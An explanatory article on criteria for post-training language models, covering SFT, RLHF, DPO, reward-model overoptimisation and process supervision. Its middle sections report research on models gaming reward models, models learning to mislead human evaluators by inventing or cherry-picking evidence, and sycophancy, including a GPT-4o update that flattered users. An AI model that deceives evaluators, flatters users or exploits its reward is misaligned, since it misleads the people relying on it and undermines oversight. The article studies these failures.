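# Training language models on criteria other than human preference feedback

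## How a language model is trained after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. In pretraining, developers train the network on a vast body of writing. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a model that answers questions, writes code or works through problems.

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also train models to imitate experts' reasoning, match experts' conclusions, pass automatic checks, score well against a written list of criteria, or follow written principles. These methods differ in their training criterion, which is the quantity that training increases or decreases and serves as the working definition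 of a good output.

### From continuing text to answering

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), so a freshly pretrained model continues a text as similar texts continue. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which such a model may respond with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, also produced the fact, but stopped after two sentences.

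A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible answer, and for that reason researchers treat it as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each available action a probability. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the policy as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

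Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each token becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so an early choice affects everything after it.

Pretraining does not determine which of a model's many probable outputs is a good one. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, describes a patient with adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory disorder, whose illness closely resembled Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. A pretrained model could continue the description with a confident wrong diagnosis, an exam question, a referral letter or a careful argument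 for Still's disease, all of which are plausible text. Zhao and colleagues write that what counts as "better" after pretraining depends on the setting. Whoever trains the model therefore has to choose a criterion and express it as a number that a computer can calculate.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct choice is to take an example of a good answer, a demonstration, and make that text more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

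$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A token the model already gives a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss; a token at 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore mostly pushes the model toward the parts of the demonstration it would not have written. Developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his post-training course, so that the model learns to write responses rather than user messages.

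Pretraining uses the same formula on different text. The formula gives every token equal weight. In the Still's disease report, the colour of the rash was evidence against spotted fever, but the word for that colour has the same weight in the sum as the "the" earlier in the sentence.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model writes its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. The standard objective, which training pushes up, is

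$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a single number for output $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward may come from a reward model, which predicts human comparisons, or from an automatic check. The first term is the average reward over the current model's outputs. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

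The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it here, one samples outputs from the model in training, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under that model to its probability under the reference, and averages the results. The divergence is zero if the models are identical and grows when the trained model often writes things that the reference would almost never write. The order of the models matters. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two diagnoses and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37, but with the roles swapped it is 0.51. SFT also minimises a KL divergence, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10*, but averages over the demonstrations instead of the model's own outputs. SFT therefore heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability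 to anything in the demonstrations, while the KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies only to what the model itself writes.

The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

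$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the correct diagnosis is Still's disease, the reference model gives it 10% and spotted fever 90%, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The best policy then names Still's disease 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model gives Still's disease zero probability, so does the best policy for every $\beta$. Real models seldom assign exactly zero, but much the same problem arises in practice, because an answer that never appears among the model's attempts can't earn a reward.

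Developers use the penalty because a reward often measures what they want imperfectly, and a model that moves far from its starting point can earn high rewards for poor outputs. Lambert considers this failure much less likely with rewards from checks than with reward models. He reports that two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were trained without a KL penalty to a reference model. Without the penalty, $\beta = 0$ and the objective is the average reward.

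SFT and reinforcement learning are more similar than their formulas suggest. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes both updates in one form, in which training adjusts the probability of text according to a weight. SFT gives all demonstrated text the same positive weight, while reinforcement learning gives the model's own text a weight that depends on its reward and can be negative.

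Most finished models have been trained on several criteria in turn. According to the RLHF Book, the recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then about ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It is therefore hard to attribute any trait of such a model to a single criterion.

### Reasoning traces, and who wrote the training text

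A reasoning trace is the written steps that come before an answer, whether a person or a model wrote them. It is the first part of $y$. SFT on a trace makes each of its steps more probable, whereas a reward that depends only on the final answer reinforces whatever steps preceded a correct one. A trace does not necessarily record how anyone reached the conclusion. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci et al., 2025) uses the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert argues through a difficult case in front of colleagues. The paper describes the published cases as highly curated teaching material, meant to demonstrate an idealised process of reasoning.

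Training text is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a doctor or another model. This distinction doesn't depend on how the text is scored. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trains a small student model to match a teacher model, and its two conditions differ only in whether the student or the teacher writes the text on which the two models are compared. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix, work on preference training uses the term more loosely, and also counts text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model as on-policy.

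*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. A model trained on doctors' reports has practised continuing doctors' sentences. If it starts by misjudging the rash, it is writing in a context that no report contains, and each further mistake can take it further from what it practised. On-policy training works on the model's own mistakes, but it usually provides little feedback, like playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Off-policy text, by contrast, can contain good reasoning that the model would not have produced itself.

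Some methods combine the advantages of training a model on its own output and giving it feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher model scores each token the student model writes. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who started from a supervised fine-tuned model and reached 74.4% on a 2024 mathematics competition with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours. The gain depends on having a teacher that is already good at the task.

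### Success over several attempts

Because a policy gives probabilities, one attempt says little about what a model can do. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. To estimate this chance for $k$ attempts, evaluators draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is larger than $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes at least one correct sample, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an OpenAI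 model for writing code.

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and problems differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 897 of their medical cases. It found the diagnosis in 16% of cases with one attempt, 28% with five and 33% with ten. If the model had had the same 16% chance on every case, ten attempts would have solved 83% of them. Evidently it could solve some cases but had almost no chance on a large share of the others.

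Pass@k helps separate two effects of training. A model may more often give an answer it could already find, which raises pass@1, or it may start solving problems it almost never solved before, which raises pass@k at large $k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the whole curve up to 256 attempts because pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ can move in opposite directions. Ten candidate diagnoses help a patient only if somebody can tell which one is right.

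### One diagnosis, six signals

The Still's disease case could supply a training signal in at least six ways.

| Signal | What the case would supply | How training could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | A physician reads an answer that argues for spotted fever and one that argues for Still's disease, and picks the better | Fit a reward model to many such choices, then reinforce outputs with high predicted scores |
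| Recorded reasoning | The doctors' argument that a salmon-coloured rash, worse when the fever spiked, spoke against spotted fever | SFT on the argument together with the diagnosis |
| Final answer alone | The words "adult-onset Still's disease" | SFT on the diagnosis, or inference of the goal or reasoning behind it |
| Check against the confirmed diagnosis | A match or a mismatch with the model's own answer | Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 |
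| Rubric | Points for considering spotted fever, for using the timing of the rash, for proposing useful tests | Reinforcement learning on the total that a judge model awards |
| Written principle | "Give reasons for a diagnosis that a colleague could examine" | A model judges or revises outputs by the principle, and the results become training data |

Medical research already produces most of this material, though largely for evaluation. Buckley and colleagues gave physicians pairs of unlabelled case discussions, one by an expert and one by their AI system, and the physicians rated the system's higher on average. The ratings covered justification, citations and how engaging the text was for learners. An overall preference between two answers can also mix such qualities. The same team scored proposed testing plans with a short rubric: 2 points if the plan covered the tests the doctors ordered,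 1 if it differed but would have helped, and 0 if it would not have helped. Wu and colleagues point out that physicians must explain their reasoning to secure informed consent and to work with colleagues, so the principle in the table also has a basis in ordinary practice.

In some cases, even the check depends on someone's judgement. *Hx2Dx* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark, uses case reports in which tissue examination or another definitive test often supports the final diagnosis. Still's disease has no single definitive test, so doctors diagnose it largely by ruling out alternatives.

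These signals can disagree about the same answer. A model that names Still's disease without ever considering spotted fever passes the check but fails the rubric. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of clinical scenarios, so this conflict occurs in practice. A fluent argument for spotted fever might win a comparison but fail the check. For each training approach, we therefore have to ask what must be true of the target behaviour for the signal to lead to it.

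## The case for human preference feedback

A person giving preference feedback only has to recognise the better of two answers, not write a good one or define what makes it good. A family doctor who would never have thought of Still's disease may notice that one argument accounts for the timing of the rash and another doesn't. Supporters of preference feedback hold that people can recognise much of what they want from a language model even when they can't produce or define it.

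### Recognising what nobody can specify

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered how to write a reward function for a robot that scrambles an egg. The function would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a simple reward function often scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Demonstrations don't help if nobody can give one, as can happen when a robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

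Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Each choice took three to five seconds. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, agents learned most of a set of simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without access to the true reward. On some tasks they outperformed agents trained on the true reward. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

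OpenAI then applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that about 57% of the requests in their data were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. One sample request was for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. There is no answer key for such a story, but most readers can pick the better of two attempts.

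Labellers preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained on human preference feedback, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was trained to increase labeller preference, so these win rates can't show that preference was the right criterion. More independent evidence comes from tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

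Lambert adds in the *RLHF Book* that comparisons might teach a model something that demonstrations don't, because a comparison applies to whole responses rather than single tokens and also identifies a response to avoid.

### From comparisons to a policy

Developers start with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, sample several answers to each prompt, and ask people to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

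The next step is to fit a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score $r(x,y)$ instead of a next token. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Suppose the argument for Still's disease scores 1.2 and the argument for spotted fever scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a judge will prefer the first argument 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

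Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With the scores above, a judge who picks Still's disease adds 0.31 to the loss. A judge who picks spotted fever adds 1.31, and this choice pushes the two scores together more strongly than the other pushes them apart. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is clear.

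Finally, reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score, usually with a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy multiplies the first answer's probability by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$ and leaves the second's unchanged. After rescaling, the first answer has a probability of about 88% and the second about 12%.

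### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on the exact solution for the best policy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can rearrange that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

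The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

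In the earlier example, where the policy moved from 50–50 to 88–12 with $\beta = 0.5$, the difference inside the brackets is $0.5\log(0.88/0.5) - 0.5\log(0.12/0.5)$, or about 1, which matches the difference between the rewards. The policy's probabilities therefore act as the reward model. In the original experiments, DPO performed about as well as existing RLHF methods or better, with almost no tuning.

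Both routes assume that judges can tell good answers from bad ones, that their choices reflect a stable scale, and that one scale can represent many people. Even if these assumptions hold, the fitted scores are only estimates.

### Errors in the reward model

Training favours outputs with high scores, and some outputs score highly only because of errors in the reward model. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this effect is usually too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

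The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which one draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with 60,000.

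Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise can explain only part of the pattern. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then quality would rise half as much as the score and would never fall as the score rose. Since quality did fall, the errors of real reward models must have some other structure.

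Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature for a policy to exploit, did not prevent it. Researchers still can't say exactly how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but did not identify an explicit law for it.

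The original method included a partial remedy. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour during training, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New comparisons correct a reward model that has drifted from its judges' preferences, but they can't help where the judges themselves are wrong.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

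Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

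After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. When the reward model was trained on general chatbot comparisons, evaluators accepted 70% of wrong answers about the stories, up from 47%. When the reward model was made for the task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the stories or invented it, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

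These results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward model scored arguments about a story without receiving the story. The policy received only the opening of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in roughly 87% of cases. Under those conditions, training could reward arguments for being plausible but hardly for being correct.

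Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little, but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text was probably not its only cause. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming models. The programming experiment has a different weakness. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs during training for passing the two simplest tests, a criterion they chose to imitate how people check code.

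The surviving finding is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. People did accept more wrong answers from those models, and a judge that can't check an answer may reward persuasion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence from a different set-up. After RLHF, the share of responses receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

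### Sycophancy

Judges who can recognise a correct answer may still prefer one that agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. If a patient writes that their rash must be spotted fever, a sycophantic model finds reasons to agree.

The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

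Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. In this case, the considered judgement of a few people was more reliable than the quick approval of many. Chandna and colleagues draw a related distinction between feedback from users and from annotators, and the GPT-4o episode is evidence mainly about users.

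Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that optimisation makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with a false belief are over-represented among high-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to judges who prefer agreement only 62% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy agrees 54% of the time. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, because there is little agreement to amplify. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to grow on questions where the model was already unsure.

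Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a false belief above correction. For each of many questions containing such a belief, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring of many samples then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, so the same reward model can make a policy more or less sycophantic depending on the question. The percentage may differ for replies that models produce without being told whether to agree.

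*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone. It shows that biased feedback predictably makes an agent sycophantic if the agent can represent honesty and agreement only as opposite ends of one scale. Real models may well represent the two separately, so the experiments by Shapira and colleagues are stronger evidence.

### One scale for many people

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT learned from the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The model hedged too much on simple questions, which the team suspects came from telling labellers to reward humility.

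Pooling disagreement into one score can also rank an answer above one that most labellers prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that RLHF with many labellers amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how highly voters rank it. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40 rank them medium, long, short. If they compare every pair equally often, the medium answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the short one wins 60%. The reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although 60 labellers prefer the short one. If the data didn't include the long answer, the short one would score highest.

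A medium answer may be a sensible compromise, but the outcome depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include, and optimisation then exaggerates the majority's preference. If 73% of judges prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the less popular answer about once in 22,000 attempts. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first post on the withdrawn update, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default can suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

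### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. One judge may favour the argument for Still's disease because it explains the rash, and another because it is shorter. Both choices produce the same data, but the judges would disagree about a short, wrong argument. On this view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a model that has only the preferences has a poor basis for predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

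A single score also assumes that people can always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. That person may find neither option better without considering them equal. Preference training cannot represent such a judgement. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the data.

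Preferences also change, partly because of the systems trained on them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the training data are fixed on the day of collection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interaction. A system could then score well by shaping what people want, and a criterion based only on expressed preferences couldn't distinguish this from serving them well.

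Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that labellers judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and seldom report what they personally want. These are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, in the paper's terms. In their view, a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. Comparisons would be evidence about those standards, so they don't conclude that developers should stop collecting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people readily trade one value against another.

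*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. The objection is stronger against that inference than against the training method. It matters in practice when approval and good conduct conflict. A flattering answer that users like is a success if preferences are the target, but a measurement error if they are evidence about a standard. OpenAI took the latter view when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that trial users had liked, citing its written specification, which discourages sycophancy.

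### Better judges, assisted judges and more varied raters

Defenders of preference feedback can accept most of the evidence above and argue that it shows a need for better feedback. Their best support is the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, in which the same kind of reward model that had seemed to encourage deception coincided with a large gain in accuracy once the full stories were available. Expert judges with plenty of time would help further, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for training at scale.

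Wen and colleagues therefore call for research on assisting human evaluators. This assistance has to do more than provide tools, because the evaluators in their study could already run each program on their own test cases, and their error rate still rose from 31% to 46% after the model was trained.

More varied raters would make the feedback less dependent on a few people's preferences. Contractors who had labelled none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few people. But both groups came from the same vendors, so this is a modest test. Ouyang and colleagues suggest having several people label each example, giving more weight to members of a group that an answer particularly affects, and training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. The last suggestion avoids holding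 everyone to a single standard, though someone must still decide which groups to include.

Varied raters could still all prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person believes the mistakes in the prompt. If so, using separate labellers should reduce it. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

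A more modest defence gives preference feedback a smaller role. Lambert describes it as one of several stages of post-training, concerned largely with style and qualities that are hard to quantify, while automatic checks handle problems with verifiable answers. A check would reward the diagnosis of Still's disease, and human raters would choose which of two correct explanations is clearer to the patient. This protects correctness where checks exist but leaves much of the sycophancy problem unsolved, because flattery is partly a matter of style.

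## The case for imitating recorded expert reasoning

A recording of an expert's reasoning can show how to produce a good answer, while a comparison only identifies the better of two finished ones. If a doctor talks through the Still's disease case as she works on it, the transcript records her noticing that the rash worsens with the fever and doubting spotted fever for that reason. A model fine-tuned on the transcript might therefore learn a method it can use on patients unlike any in the recordings, whereas a model trained on the diagnosis alone would have to find the method itself.

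People can also inspect the reasoning steps. A model trained on such transcripts writes its reasoning before its answer, in terms a doctor would recognise, so a doctor can object to a step without knowing whether the final diagnosis is right. Developers can also check the transcripts and remove bad arguments before training a model on them.

### Supervising process rather than outcomes

Ought, a research organisation then working on scientific literature review, turned these advantages into a general argument about machine learning in *The spectrum* (2022). It distinguished outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts everything at once to improve the final result, from process-based systems, in which people understand the steps and supervise each one directly. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system would search for studies, discard those that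 were badly designed or covered very different people, and summarise the rest. A person can judge each of these steps without learning whether the supplements worked.

This matters most when outcomes are known too late to train on, as with a government policy whose effects take thirty years to appear. Ought's other reason is that a capable enough system will find unwanted ways to raise any imperfect measure of outcomes, much as language models exploited the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Imitation avoids this problem in its usual form, because the model can lower its training loss only by making the experts' words more probable.

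Ought argues for more than imitation, however. It proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, then collecting either demonstrations or feedback for each. Training on feedback about steps again gives the policy a score it can exploit. OpenAI used such feedback in mathematics, and its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on judgements of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on outcomes. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the general idea mainly to Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons.

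Ought conceded that training on outcomes has usually worked better. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and later got much better results from end-to-end training. Developers of a system built from meaningful parts have a similar incentive to tune all the parts together, because doing so can almost always raise a chosen metric, but then no part can be understood alone. The case for supervising the reasoning process is therefore strongest where nobody can measure the outcome well.

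### Think-aloud protocols and expert systems

Psychologists were recording people's reasoning long before language models existed. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, and researchers reconstruct their reasoning from the transcript. According to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), such transcripts informed the General Problem Solver, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early computer model of human reasoning. Simon and Anders Ericsson later wrote a standard account of the method. Traditional studies had only one or a few participants because coding transcripts took so long. At the pace of its human coders, the 2025 study would have needed 816 hours to code its 4,947 recordings. A language model coded them in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed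 with each other.

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to individual cases, took up the technique because asking specialists for their rules worked badly. Specialists tend to give the textbook knowledge they learned at university instead of the knowledge they use at work. Reiter, Cawsey and colleagues met this problem while building a program to write letters that encourage people to stop smoking (*Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection*, 1997). One expert described the general structure such letters should have, but structured his own letters to actual smokers differently.

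The team then asked experts to talk into a Dictaphone while writing. The recordings showed that experts often classified and analysed a patient before starting the letter, which the team had not picked up from the letters. One expert's letter to a smoker with bronchitis warned her about heart disease and cancer. In the recording, he said he had added a sentence about other illnesses because all her stated worries concerned her chest. The letter doesn't include this reason, so a model trained only on the letters might learn to mention cancer to everyone.

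### The Visible Thoughts Project

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out to collect recordings of this kind for a language model. It chose interactive stories, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI asked authors to write down the dungeon master's thoughts at every step. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten complete stories, and up to $1 million more to anyone who could produce a hundred.

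In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. In the dungeon master's thoughts, a student named Morven has found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says only that it sounded like Morven and that he hopes nobody sets the academy on fire. A reader of the thoughts knows why he says this and what is likely to happen next.

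The plan was to train a model to write the thoughts first and then a story based on them. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict how the story would develop, and that editing the thoughts would change the story in a controllable way. Editing is the harder test, because a model could write plausible thoughts and then a story that doesn't depend on them.

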